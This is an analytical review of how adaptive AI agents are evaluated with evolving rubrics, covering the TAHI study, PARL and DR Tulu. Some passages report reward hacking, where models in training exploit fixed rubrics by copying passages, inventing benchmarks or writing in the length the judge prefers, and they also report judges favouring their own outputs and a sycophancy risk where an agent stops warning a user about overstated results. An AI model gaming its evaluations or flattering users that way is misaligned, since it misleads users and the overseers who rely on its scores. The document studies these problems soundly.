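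In another of the study's experiments, Wang and colleagues took the logs from the ten people whose agent never changed and had Sonnet build memory and skills from them, once from all the users' actions and once from their messages alone. In writing, the unadapted agent scored 80.8 per cent, the agent with notes from messages 81.9, and the agent with notes from all actions 84.9. For charts, the scores were 66.4, 68.0 and 75.6. Sonnet wrote both sets of notes, so if its general knowledge were the main source of the gain, the notes from messages should have helped more. This is some evidence that most of the benefit depends on seeing what the user changed.

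For the same reason, the experiment supports an interface with more than a message box, though perhaps less strongly than it seems to. These users could make changes in other ways and did not need to describe edits they had already made. With only a message box, they would have typed more, and their messages would have been more informative.

The participants also wrote general criteria for their type of task, which the researchers used to build the held-out rubrics. A more demanding comparison would give an agent such a list before its first session. This would show how much of the gain requires 20 sessions of observation and how much a user could get by filling in a form.

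### The cost of remembering

Adapting an agent's weights costs less to run than adapting it through context, because the agent has no memory or skill files to read. The weight group's agents needed 62.6 per cent fewer input tokens for writing abstracts and 88.3 per cent fewer for making charts. Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token.

The agents also differed in how much they wrote. Compared with the unadapted agent, the weight group's agents wrote 9.1 per cent less on writing tasks and 4.4 per cent less on charts, while the context group's agents wrote 20.1 and 6.1 per cent more. Most of the extra text was in messages to the user, which were 143 to 176 per cent longer than the unadapted agent's. Wang and colleagues suggest that wordy notes in an agent's context make the agent wordy too. A user who prefers brevity might therefore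 get a shorter abstract but a longer message about it.

These savings apply only to running the agent, not to the training after every session in the weight group or Sonnet's work on the notes in the context group. Which method costs less overall depends on how many tasks the user brings between updates.

### What the agents picked up

Wang and colleagues also sorted the criteria by subject to see which kinds of expertise the agents had learned. They counted a criterion as a gain if the adapted agent met it and the unadapted agent failed it, and as a remaining gap if the adapted agent failed it and the final draft met it.

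In writing tasks, the agents learned mechanical rules most easily. They learned 70.4 to 73.7 per cent of what users wanted in surface form, such as word limits or a ban on dashes, and in terminology, such as spelling out an acronym at first use. They learned only 41.9 to 43.4 per cent of what users wanted in framing the research problem and in choosing which numbers, datasets or examples to include. A word limit applies to every abstract in the same way, but the agent has to understand each new paper to choose the right number to quote, and a note from the last paper is of limited help.

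Charts followed a similar pattern. The largest share of users' criteria, 38.5 per cent, concerned titles, legends and labels. The agents met 94.4 per cent of the requirements for a valid web page and 75.2 per cent of those for accurate data. But 60.1 per cent of users' expertise on colour, which includes deciding what to highlight, was still missing under one method and 50.0 per cent under the other.

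Both methods learned roughly the same things in similar proportions. The analysis shows little sign that weight adaptation is better at learning habits that are hard to put into words, which is its supposed advantage. The rubric may partly explain this, since it measures only what someone was able to write down as a criterion. The counting method also hides losses. If adaptation broke something that the unadapted agent did well and the user then repaired it, the failure is counted as expertise not yet learned.

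### Shared standards and merged agents

Users want many of the same things. Wang and colleagues called a criterion "shared" if more than 60 per cent of the other users' rubrics for the same task also covered it, and "personal" otherwise. By this definition, 67.9 per cent of the writing criteria and 70.7 per cent of the chart criteria were shared. For instance, users agreed that claims should rest on concrete numbers, but one liked numbered lists of findings and another avoided them.

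The agents improved more on personal criteria than on shared ones. In writing, context adaptation gained 6.2 points on personal criteria and 0.3 on shared ones, while weight adaptation gained 9.4 and 1.9. For charts, context adaptation gained 19.6 and 6.1 points, and weight adaptation gained 13.8 and 8.8. Wang and colleagues present the shared gains as evidence that adapting an agent to one person improves it for others. That may be true of charts, but the shared gains in writing are close to zero, probably because the unadapted model already follows the common conventions. The paper also doesn't describe the obvious test of giving one user's adapted agent to another user.

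The researchers did try to combine the agents, using data from the people whose agent had not adapted during their sessions. They had Sonnet combine the users' notes into a single text, trained a new adapter on everyone's data, and averaged the numbers in the separate adapters. On charts, all three merged agents beat the unadapted one, by 1.1 points with the merged notes, 3.3 with the jointly trained adapter and 3.1 with averaging. On writing, the merged notes lost 2.7 points and the jointly trained adapter lost 2.3, while averaging gained 1.0. The paper describes the writing results as smaller gains, although two of the three are losses.

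In writing, the merged notes lost 4.4 points on shared criteria and the jointly trained adapter lost 4.7, while all three merged agents gained on personal criteria. This is unexpected, because merging should preserve what users have in common and blur their differences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had little left to learn about the shared conventions of abstracts. They also point out that users had been correcting an agent that never changed, so their feedback may have been out of date for an agent that had begun to learn. Neither point fully explains the drop on shared criteria.

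Averaging adapters is also a crude way to combine them, because it can mix parts that weren't trained together. An adapter's change to a grid of weights is the product of two thin grids, B × A. The researchers' description suggests that they averaged five users' B grids and A grids separately. If so, the product of the two averages contains 25 terms, 20 of which combine one person's B with another person's A. Averaging the users' B × A products instead would avoid this but produce a larger adapter.

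Plain averaging also gives every user equal weight, however different they are. *MTA* (2025) instead compares a new user's past writing with that of a fixed set of earlier users, picks the two most similar users, and blends their adapters in proportion to the similarity. The new user then starts with a model adapted to people with similar histories, and the provider doesn't have to keep a full adapter for everyone.

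How well this works depends on whether the set includes someone similar enough. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested the idea with nearly 1,000 adapters that users had uploaded for a single Llama model. Merging adapters improved on the base model but did little better than training a new adapter on the same data used to choose the mixture. It could help when the pool contained highly relevant adapters. Other people's adapters might therefore be most useful to a new TAHI user in the first sessions, before the user has made many edits to train on.

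## The TAHI study: how the rubrics were built and what they measure

Every score in the TAHI study is the share of rubric criteria met, so its meaning depends on where the criteria came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and revised the rubrics for the 20 tasks that participants worked on, subject to the participants' corrections.

### One rubric, from first list to last

Suppose the doctoral student asks for another abstract. The agent proposes a plan, and Sonnet writes criteria to test whether the file from each step fits that step's description. It writes five criteria for the abstract. The agent then writes a draft, and Sonnet passes it on all five. Sonnet's grading instructions call for only a list of passes and fails, so the student sees five green checks without reasons.

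She disagrees with the last one. Sonnet counted the phrase "improve substantially" in the draft as reporting a main finding, so she changes the check to a cross. She also deletes a vague opening sentence and triggers another round. Sonnet rewords the fifth criterion to require a number and adds a sixth about the opening. After the agent revises the draft, she spells out an acronym and triggers one more round, and Sonnet adds a seventh criterion. She is happy with the next version and stops.

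| Criterion on the final list | Origin | First draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 250 words | First list | Pass | Pass |
| A single paragraph | First list | Pass | Pass |
| States the research problem | First list | Pass | Pass |
| Describes the method | First list | Pass | Pass |
| Reports the main finding with a number | Reworded after her correction | Fail | Pass |
| First sentence names the specific problem | Added after her deletion | Fail | Pass |
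| Spells out each acronym at first use | Added after her edit | Fail | Pass |

The first draft met all five criteria that existed when the agent wrote it, but it meets only four of the seven on the final list, so its solo success rate is 57 per cent. The last two criteria were added after the student had looked at that draft, so its marks on them come from later automatic grading. This limits how much her power to overturn marks improves the accuracy of the published scores.

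The score also gives every criterion the same weight, so an unexplained acronym lowers it as much as a missing result. It gives partial credit too, which can make a draft look closer to finished than it is. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4 per cent on 615 questions from business-school cases when each criterion earned separate credit, but it met every criterion on only 49.6 per cent of the questions. Wang and colleagues do not report how many first drafts met a whole rubric, which would better indicate how often a user could accept a draft without editing it.

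### Rubrics for tasks that no participant did

Participants never worked on the 30 held-out tasks, so there were no sessions to build rubrics from. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to ask each person for 30 more rubrics, so each participant instead wrote one list of guidelines for abstracts or charts in general.

Sonnet then merged this list with the rubrics from the participant's 20 sessions, typically into 10 to 20 criteria. It was told to keep every guideline the participant had written and to show which new criterion covered it. It was also told to take recurring themes, such as label placement, from the session rubrics and leave out anything tied to one task, including criteria that only checked plotted numbers against the instruction. Finally, Sonnet wrote a rubric for each held-out task from the task's own instruction, making sure it agreed with the guidelines and the summary.

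These rubrics are easier to satisfy. The unadapted agent met 86 to 90 per cent of their criteria, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the tasks that participants had worked on. General criteria leave out most of the small, specific things that a user corrects after seeing a draft.

### Comparing three sources of criteria

Wang and colleagues also asked whether evolved rubrics are better than the usual alternatives, lists that a language model wrote from the task instruction and lists that people wrote. They graded the agent's first drafts on all three kinds of rubric. Participants had gone on to revise these drafts, so the researchers reasoned that the drafts must have had faults and that a comprehensive rubric should give them low scores.

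First drafts scored 98.3 per cent for abstracts and 88.7 per cent for charts on the model-written rubrics, but 82.3 and 66.4 per cent on the evolved rubrics. The model-written rubrics for abstracts were therefore almost useless for finding what users would change.

The advantage of 16.0 to 22.3 per cent claimed for evolved rubrics in the paper's abstract is the difference between these scores in percentage points, and it applies only to the model-written rubrics. The relative difference is much larger. The share of failed criteria rose about tenfold for abstracts, from 1.7 to 17.7 per cent, and about threefold for charts, from 11.3 to 33.6 per cent.

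The evolved rubrics had a less consistent advantage over rubrics written by people. In abstracts, criteria collected over whole sessions found about the same share of failures as a list an experienced writer had written once. In charts, the evolved rubrics found 17.9 per cent more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the doctoral students wrote better lists because they were more expert and more motivated than the chart makers. Another possible explanation is that each person wrote only one general list for all the tasks, while the evolved rubrics were specific to each task. A general list cannot require a dashed line at a particular value, and chart instructions contain many such details. The study can't separate these explanations.

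*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that language models write poor rubrics. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction. The researchers then tested how well language models could pick the better answer in 1,147 pairs, using either these criteria or their own. They found a 27 per cent gap in accuracy in favour of the human criteria. The annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so that they could not tailor the criteria to them, whereas TAHI's rubrics are deliberately tailored to a draft.

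### How many criteria users share

A criterion counts as shared if more than 60 per cent of the other users' rubrics for the same task cover it. Wang and colleagues had a language model make these comparisons, and the wording did not have to match. "Under 250 words" would count as covering "word count below 250", and a broad criterion could cover a narrower one. In a group of five users, at least three of the other four users' rubrics must cover the criterion. If the comparison included all 15 people in a domain, at least nine of the other 14 must cover it.

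About 68 to 71 per cent of the criteria were shared, and Wang and colleagues interpret these as the guidelines of a professional community. The rest varied from person to person. For example, some chart makers cared about how the web page was coded, while others wanted error bars and significance tests.

But Sonnet wrote the first version of each user's rubric for a task, so the rubrics did not start out independent. Suppose Sonnet's first lists are much alike, and a final rubric has 15 criteria, 12 of them from the first list. Then 80 per cent of the criteria could count as shared because users left them unchanged, even if the users never agreed about anything.

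If most shared criteria came from Sonnet's first lists, that would also help explain why adaptation gained so little on shared criteria in writing. First drafts already met 98.3 per cent of the criteria that a model wrote for abstracts, which left almost nothing to gain on them. They met a smaller share of the model-written criteria for charts, and the shared gains were larger there. Counting only the criteria that arose from something a user did would show how far users agree. The paper does not report that count, or how the results change with a threshold of 50 or 80 per cent.

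### Scoring a draft on its own corrections

The last three criteria in the table came from the student's corrections to her first draft, so that draft fails them and her final draft, which contains the corrections, passes. Much the same will happen whenever Sonnet records a user's changes accurately, so first drafts score low and final drafts score high partly because of how the rubrics were built.

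A little arithmetic shows how much this could explain. If a first draft meets p of the n criteria on the first list, and the user's corrections add k criteria that the draft fails, its score changes from

p / n to p / (n + k)

Suppose the first lists were about as lenient as the model-written rubrics, on which abstracts scored 98.3 per cent. For the score to fall to 82.3 per cent, about one in six of the final criteria would have to be new ones that the draft fails. For charts, the figure is one in four. A few corrections per task would therefore produce the whole difference between model-written and evolved rubrics.

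Those corrections were real, and a rubric that records them contains something Sonnet's first list missed. But the low scores do not show that the rubric is comprehensive, because a comprehensive rubric should also catch faults in drafts the user has never seen. If the student's first draft did not exaggerate its results, she had no reason to object to exaggeration, and another agent's exaggerated abstract might meet every criterion on her list.

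The circularity also affects the main result, the comparison between adapted and unadapted agents, though less obviously. Both agents' drafts are scored with the same rubrics, but those rubrics were developed from corrections to the adapted agent's drafts, and participants in the adaptation groups never reviewed the unadapted agent's drafts.

This can make the gain from adaptation look smaller than it was, in two ways. By the student's twelfth session, her agent may already open each abstract with the specific problem. She then has nothing to correct in the opening, so the rubric may not mention it, and the unadapted agent would lose no points for a vague first sentence. If her agent leaves out a number and she adds it, her edit creates a criterion that the adapted draft fails and the unadapted draft may happen to meet.

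The rubrics can also be biased toward the adapted agent. That agent writes the plan, and the first criteria test whether the file fits it. If the plan calls for the problem, then the method, then three numbered findings, Sonnet may require all three parts. The unadapted agent works from its own plan and could lose marks for a structure the student would have liked just as well. Sonnet may also require features that appeared in a draft the student had accepted. Szymanski and colleagues found that, when writing criteria, language models followed the outputs they had seen more closely than people did.

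The paper does not show which bias is larger. Participants never corrected drafts for the held-out tasks, but the adapted agents still gained 2.2 to 5.0 points on them, so rubrics built from corrections to the same draft cannot explain all of the improvement.

The held-out rubrics have a different weakness, because in the context groups Sonnet read the same sessions to write both the agent's notes and the criteria for testing the agent. Suppose the student deleted an opening sentence only to meet a word limit, and Sonnet concluded that she dislikes general openings. If that mistake went into both the notes and the held-out rubric, the agent would avoid general openings and gain a mark for satisfying a preference she never had.

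This applies less to the weight groups, because their agents learned from pairs of drafts and had no notes from Sonnet. Their held-out gains were 5.0 points for both abstracts and charts, compared with 3.3 for abstracts and 2.2 for charts in the context groups. Sonnet's notes therefore cannot be the only source of the held-out improvement. However, participants in the weight groups could still see Sonnet's marks and criteria on screen while they worked.

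### Whether Sonnet's marks are right

Even a good criterion can be marked incorrectly, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often Sonnet's marks agree with people's. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of personalized agents that operate mobile phones, compared a language model's marks with human marks on 100 recorded tasks and found that they agreed on 95.7 per cent of individual criteria. Agreement may be lower in TAHI, because it is easier to tell whether an agent has completed an action on a phone than whether an abstract is free of vague qualifiers.

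Participants in TAHI could overturn any mark, so the researchers could make a rough estimate by counting how often the study's records show them doing so. But a participant who never looked at the marks would leave the same record as one who agreed with them all.

The grading prompt that Wang and colleagues print gives Sonnet the contents of the output files, which for a chart means the code of a web page, and doesn't mention a picture of the finished chart. Some of the participants' criteria were about overlapping labels or bars cut off at the edge, which are obvious on a screen but often hard to work out from code.

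Mistakes that affect both agents equally would not create a false gain. If Sonnet wrongly passed a tenth of all failed criteria, both scores would rise and the difference between them would shrink slightly. The comparison would be distorted if Sonnet wrongly passed one agent's failures more often than the other's. Suppose both agents truly meet 80 per cent of the criteria, but Sonnet wrongly passes 10 per cent of the unadapted agent's failures and 20 per cent of the adapted agent's. The unadapted agent would score 82 per cent and the adapted agent 84 per cent, a false gain of two points.

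Language models can show this uneven leniency towards their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text avoided commas or a piece of code passed a test, so every mark had a known correct answer. The study divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

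Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier version of TAHI's judge, had a ratio of 1.78 on the code tests but 0.98 on instructions such as the ban on commas. GPT-5's ratio on the code tests was about 20. A majority vote among five judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

TAHI's drafts came from a Qwen model, so Sonnet was not grading its own writing. But the agents in the context groups followed notes that Sonnet had written, and may have picked up some of its habits. Pombal and colleagues tested judges on their own outputs and those of related models, so their results don't show how a judge treats another model's draft based on the judge's notes. A second judge from another company would be an inexpensive safeguard. For word limits and banned punctuation, a short program would be more reliable than any judge.

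### What the validation check covers

Drafts might score low on a rubric because its criteria are bad. To check for this, Wang and colleagues graded the final drafts, which users and agents had produced together, on all three kinds of rubric. The final drafts scored high on all three. Wang and colleagues conclude that the criteria are sound and that first drafts fail the evolved rubrics because of faults in the drafts.

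The check does show that the evolved rubrics did not contain many impossible or contradictory criteria, because the final drafts would have failed those too. The final drafts also scored high on the model-written and human-written rubrics, which suggests that users did not ruin them by ordinary standards while changing them to suit themselves.

But the final drafts and the evolved criteria came from the same corrections, so they would agree even if a correction was a whim. If a participant insisted that every abstract contain exactly seven sentences, Sonnet would add the criterion, the agent would comply, and the final draft would pass the check. The check again uses an automatic judge, so it cannot reveal that judge's mistakes, and it does not compare adapted agents with unadapted ones.

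### Tests with the same people

The most direct test would be to show each participant two unlabelled first drafts for every held-out task, one from their adapted agent and one from the unadapted agent, in random order. Participants would say which draft they preferred and how much work it still needed. With 30 tasks and 20 people, this would give 600 comparisons, and the agents have already written the drafts. Analysing the answers person by person would show how many of the 20 people were better served by their adapted agent.

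The labels matter because people who know an agent has been learning from them may expect it to be better. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

The participants would have to do the rating themselves, since people are poor judges of someone else's preferences. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human raters agreed on 94.4 per cent of comparisons for ordinary prompts but only 40.0 per cent for prompts personalized to a particular user, although the personalized sample was small.

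Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built an assistant that writes literature reports tailored to a researcher's interests, and asked 21 people to rate what it produced for them. They then had LLM judges predict the ratings, but the judges never did better than a rule that always guesses the most common answer. In interviews, participants pointed out nine kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed, such as a profile that overstated the user's expertise.

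One way to test the rubrics would be to have participants write criteria and grade drafts before seeing Sonnet's criteria or grades. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* used this procedure with three trained annotators to check its automatic rubrics and grades. The drawback for TAHI is that people discover some of their criteria only by looking at a draft, as the EvalGen study showed. Each participant could instead correct a draft from a third agent, and the resulting rubric could be used to grade new drafts from the adapted and unadapted agents. The criteria would still come from real corrections, but neither of those two agents' drafts would have prompted them.

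Wang and colleagues could run a quicker test without new data from participants by grading both agents' drafts only on the general guidelines that participants have already written in their own words. The paper gives scores for first and final drafts on lists that people wrote, but does not use those lists to compare adapted agents with unadapted ones.

Even a clear preference for the adapted drafts would leave the risks of adaptation untested. The paper's introduction mentions that language models can drift away from users' original opinions, but the study does not test whether working with an adapting agent changed what participants wanted. It also does not test for sycophancy. If the student keeps deleting warnings that her abstract overstates a result, Sonnet may add a criterion against such warnings, and an agent that stops giving them will score higher. Experts who have read the paper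 being summarized could check the abstracts for accuracy, using criteria that the student cannot change.

To detect a change in preferences, researchers would need to measure them before the first session and after the last. Participants could rank the same set of unlabelled abstracts or charts both times. Doing 20 tasks would probably change preferences somewhat by itself, so the ten people whose agent never changed would be the comparison group. If the rankings of people with adapting agents moved further towards their own agent's style, that would be a sign of preference capture.

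## Rubrics learned from a user's history: PARL and the problem of evaluation drift

TAHI's rubrics came from people's corrections to an agent's drafts, so they could cover only the faults those drafts contained. A user's earlier writing is evidence that doesn't depend on the agent. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn such writing into a personal rubric, a method they call PARL.

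PARL sets three requirements for a personal rubric. Representativeness means the criteria cover the main preferences visible in the user's past work. User-consistency means they hold across that work, so a quirk of one text doesn't become a rule. Discriminativeness means they separate the user's own writing from good text written by a model. "Is clearly written" may be true of everything a person has produced, but it fails the third requirement because it is also true of almost any competent draft.

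### From old texts to a rubric

PARL uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write its rubrics. The model reads up to ten of the user's latest texts and proposes ten criteria, each a single statement about how the person writes. For one Amazon reviewer, the criteria included casual language, run-on sentences, and a habit of judging films by their entertainment value, pacing and suitability for families.

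PARL then checks each proposed criterion against all of those past texts and deletes the criterion if too few texts meet it. The threshold can be as high as 100 per cent, in which case PARL deletes a criterion that even one text fails to meet.

Training is meant to make the criteria discriminative. For each user, Qiu and colleagues hold back the latest text and use five other methods to generate a text for the same task. A rubric's score for a text, S, is the average probability, across its criteria, that a judge model answers yes. The rubric writer's reward depends on how far the user's text leads each generated one:

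Γ = σ(20 × [S(user) − S(imitation 1)]) × … × σ(20 × [S(user) − S(imitation 5)])

σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If all six texts score the same, each factor is 0.5 and Γ is about 0.03. If the user's text leads every imitation by 0.2, each factor is about 0.98 and Γ is about 0.91. If one imitation then draws level while the other four stay 0.2 behind, Γ falls to about 0.46. A single good imitation halves the reward, so the rubric writer has to find criteria that this imitation fails.

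Qiu and colleagues tried three versions of the reward. PARL-B uses Γ, and PARL-A multiplies Γ by the score of the user's own text, so that the criteria must also describe the user well. Both versions halve the reward if only one criterion passes the consistency check. PARL-0 leaves out Γ and rewards only a high score for the user's text.

### How well the rubrics recognize their users

The experiments used Amazon reviews by 2,242 people, Reddit posts by 2,452 and news headlines by 827. Each person's most recent text served as the test. Qwen3-8B produced the competing texts in seven ways. Some gave it no information about the user, others gave it a few of the user's past texts, and three used versions that Qiu and colleagues had trained to imitate users. A much larger Qwen model judged the texts and passed one only if it met every criterion in that user's rubric.

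| PARL-A's rubrics | User's own text | Best imitation | Model with no user history | Users with a valid rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1 | 90.5 | 27.2 | 99.3 |
| Reddit posts | 84.8 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 99.9 |
| News headlines | 83.2 | 81.4 | 33.1 | 99.0 |

All figures are percentages, and the first three columns give the share of texts that passed. PARL-A easily separates users' texts from those of a model that knows nothing about them. The gap between users and the best imitation is much smaller, at 2.6, 7.8 and 1.8 points. On headlines, 1.8 points is about 15 of the 827 writers. PARL-B does better on headlines, with a gap of 5.4 points, but worse on reviews and posts.

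Training still made a clear difference. Before training, Qwen3-8B produced a valid rubric for only 49 to 75 per cent of users, and on posts and headlines the best imitation passed its rubrics more often than the users' own texts did. A model with about 30 times as many parameters was little better at telling users' texts from imitations. A single overall mark did not help either. When the large judge read the same histories and scored texts from 1 to 5, it rated users' own Reddit posts lower than generic ones.

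The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gaps look larger than TAHI's partial-credit scoring would. On Amazon, users' own reviews met 97.7 per cent of individual criteria and the best imitation met 96.9 per cent. Rubrics had four criteria on average, so the difference is about one criterion in every 30 reviews.

The test also favours PARL, because five of the seven methods in the main test had supplied the imitations used in training. The rubrics were still somewhat effective against methods outside those five, such as NextQuill, which passed 86.7 per cent of the time on Amazon. Qiu and colleagues also report that PARL-A and PARL-B could still recognize users who were absent from the training data in reviews of CDs and vinyl records.

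PARL needs a fair amount of history. On Amazon, it trailed the best imitation by 0.7 points with two past texts, but led by 0.2 with five and 2.6 with ten. Longer rubrics did not help. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the rubric writer for the number of valid criteria, the average rose from 4.0 to 6.6, but the best imitation passed more often than the users did.

### Writing like the user and writing for the user

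PARL measures whether a text reads like a particular person's writing. That suits an agent that ghostwrites someone's reviews. But the Amazon reviewer with the run-on sentences probably wouldn't want them in a job application, and a doctoral student may want better abstracts than she writes herself. The data came from public, de-identified collections, so Qiu and colleagues could not ask the users whether the criteria described what they wanted.

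The criteria also leave out accuracy. PARL instructs the rubric writer to focus on how the person writes, whatever the subject, so that the rubric works for any future text. A review could meet every criterion even if it praises a scene that isn't in the film.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that PARL treats preferences as fixed. Suppose the student stops opening her abstracts with general background, and PARL includes a criterion only if all ten of her latest texts meet it. Her first abstract in the new style makes PARL drop any criterion that describes the old style. PARL can't add a criterion for the new style until all ten texts meet it, so for nine abstracts the rubric contains nothing about openings.

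### Rubrics that change during training

PARL finishes a rubric before using it to evaluate anything, whereas *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises rubrics while training the model they grade. Each of its rubrics is specific to a question rather than a user. The model, DR Tulu-8B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities. It answers research questions by searching the web and scientific papers, then writing a long report with citations.

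They revise the rubrics because a model in training can learn to exploit fixed ones. Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that scores well more likely, including behaviour the rubric's author never intended to reward. Ai2's blog post *DR Tulu*, which introduced the model, gives several examples. A model may sound comprehensive without bringing its sources together, cite whatever evidence is easiest to find, or write in the length and style the judge prefers. It may also copy passages word for word, which makes its citations look precise.

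A report can meet a vague criterion such as "discusses benchmarks" by inventing a benchmark, which would not satisfy a specific one such as "mentions benchmarks A and B". Shao and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the criteria a language model wrote without searching were this specific, compared with 56 per cent of those it wrote after a search.

Before training, the system therefore searches the web for each question and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in place throughout. At each training step, DR Tulu writes several reports on the question. GPT-4.1 compares them and proposes up to five more criteria. Positive ones reward a strength that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalize a fault such as copying. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every report on every criterion. The system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same.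 Of the other added criteria, it keeps those whose scores vary most, up to a fixed limit.

Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a question asking for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The initial rubric's only criterion was that the answer mention the first paper to propose the technique. During training, some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The evolving rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and answers containing code became rarer.

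Removing the evolving criteria from training lowered the average score across three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. This effect is modest compared with the gain from reinforcement learning as a whole, which raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of the improvement probably came from other parts of the training.

PARL keeps a criterion if the user's past texts consistently meet it, whereas DR Tulu deletes an added criterion once all of the model's reports meet it. Deletion makes sense in training, because DR Tulu learns by comparing reports on the same question, and a criterion that they all meet doesn't distinguish between them. But the resulting rubric would be a poor measure of progress. Harder criteria replace those the model has mastered, so its average score on the added criteria could stay flat while its reports improve.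 The model could also slip back into an old fault, and the rubric might miss it because the relevant criterion had been deleted. Chen and colleagues describe a newer method, AMARIS, that keeps diagnostic information from all of training and uses it to revise the rubric.

Shao and colleagues avoid the measurement problem by testing DR Tulu on outside benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics. The versions that earned the highest reward in training did not always score highest on these benchmarks. One explanation they suggest is that a model can learn the preferences of the judge used in training.

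### One draft, two scores

Evaluation drift is a practical problem for an agent that adapts to one person, because there is no outside benchmark for that person's taste and the agent's evolving rubric may be the only measure of its work. Suppose an abstract the agent writes for the student in March meets 6 of the 8 criteria on her rubric, a score of 75 per cent. If her corrections then add four criteria that the abstract fails, the same abstract meets 6 of 12 and scores 50 per cent.

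In May, the agent's abstract of another paper meets 8 of the 12 criteria, or 67 per cent. The agent appears to have got worse, because its score fell from 75 to 67 per cent. But if the student re-marks the March draft under the new rubric, that draft scores only 50 per cent, and the agent appears to have improved.

Both readings could be wrong. The March draft was bound to fail the four new criteria, because they were drawn from its faults. An agent that had learned nothing might still meet each of them about half the time on a new paper. Its next draft would then meet, on average, two of the four new criteria and its usual six of the original eight. Its score would rise from 6 of 12 to 8 of 12, so an unchanged agent would seem to have gained 17 points.

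Deleting criteria can also raise a score. If the student deletes the two criteria that the March draft originally failed, the draft meets 6 of 6 and scores 100 per cent. When a rubric gains criteria, the score stays the same only if the draft meets the new ones at the same rate as the old. The March draft would have to meet three of the four new criteria to stay at 75 per cent.

PARL's results show how much a pass rate can depend on the rubric. One imitator was trained through GRPO, with a reward for sharing words with the user's real text. Its Reddit posts passed 98.2 per cent of the time under PARL-0's rubrics but only 26.8 per cent under PARL-A's, with the same judge. The ranking of the imitators also changed. Another imitator, trained to copy users' texts directly, was slightly behind under PARL-0, at 97.1 per cent, but far ahead under PARL-A, at 76.0 per cent.

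### Telling the causes apart

When the score of an unchanged draft moves, the user's standards may have changed, the rubric writer may have misread the user, or the judge model may have changed. If the user's standards have changed, the rubric should follow them. If the rubric writer has misread the user, someone should undo the edit to the rubric. If the judge model has changed, the rubric may not need to change.

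The judge is the easiest to check, because the student needn't be involved at first. The operator has the old and new judges mark the same saved drafts against unchanged criteria. The old judge should mark them twice, since a language model can give different marks on different runs. If the old judge agrees with itself on 97 of 100 marks but with the new judge on only 85, most of the disagreement between the judges comes from the change of judge. The student can then look at some of the disputed marks to decide which judge is right.

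Only new grades from the student can show whether she changed her mind or the rubric writer misread her. Suppose that in March she accepted an abstract that opened with general background, but the rubric now fails it. She grades it again without seeing the rubric or her earlier grade. If she now rejects the opening, her standards have probably changed. If she still accepts it, the rubric writer probably misread her.

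One reversed grade is weak evidence, because people score the same work differently on different occasions, as Zhang and colleagues found with research ideas. The test should mix several drafts that have general openings with others that don't. The student may also have overlooked the opening in March, so it helps to ask her why she accepted it.

The dates of her corrections are another clue. If she has overturned marks on a criterion ever since it appeared, the rubric writer probably misunderstood her. If she agreed with the marks for months and then began overturning them, either she or the judge has changed. Re-marking the saved drafts with both judges should show which.

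A misreading can also do lasting damage if the agent learns from the rubric. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that poor rubrics can make evaluations less accurate and mislead the models that supply rewards in training.

### Remedies and their costs

Re-marking old work under the new rubric puts every score on the same scale. With 100 saved drafts and 12 criteria, each revision of the rubric requires 1,200 marks, and the operator has to store drafts that may contain private material. Re-marking also skews the comparison, as in the March example, because the drafts that prompted the new criteria are bound to fail them. It is fairer to have a saved copy of the earlier agent do the new task too, and to mark both drafts under the same rubric. TAHI compares its adapted agent with the unadapted one in this way. The operator then has to keep old notes or adapters and pay for a second run.

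A fixed anchor set is a collection of tasks, drafts and criteria that nobody revises. The student might grade 30 drafts once, and the operator could use them to check each new judge. New versions of the agent could also do the same tasks and be graded on the original criteria. This takes some of the student's time, and the set gradually goes out of date. If she made it in March, it doesn't measure whether the agent has learned what she wants in April. The operator must also keep the set out of the agent's memory and training data, or the agent may learn the answers. A steady result on the set doesn't prove that nothing has changed, because a rubric edit can shift a judge's preferences elsewhere without changing its agreement with a benchmark.

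Keeping dated versions of the rubric takes almost no work. The operator saves each version with its date and records which version and judge produced each score, and which user action prompted each new criterion. The student could then see that the May draft met six of the original eight criteria and two of the four added since, which is more informative than a total score of 67 per cent. But total scores are comparable only within the same version. If the rubric changes in every session, each version may have only one score, and comparisons over time have to use the criteria that the versions share.

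Asking the student to approve each change protects most directly against misreadings, because she knows why she deleted a sentence. It also takes the most attention from her. Three proposed changes per session would mean 60 decisions over 20 sessions, and she might soon start approving them without reading. The system could make this easier by asking only about criteria it would reuse on later tasks, and by showing her the edit that led to each one.

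User approval doesn't help when the user wants a bad criterion, such as a rule against warning her that her abstract overstates a result. The rubric therefore needs some accuracy and safety criteria that no user session can remove, such as "every number in the abstract appears in the paper" or "the abstract claims no more than the results support." DR Tulu similarly never deletes its first set of criteria during training. An adapting agent's permanent criteria would need the same exemption from any rule that deletes criteria every draft meets, because a good agent's drafts should nearly always meet the permanent ones.

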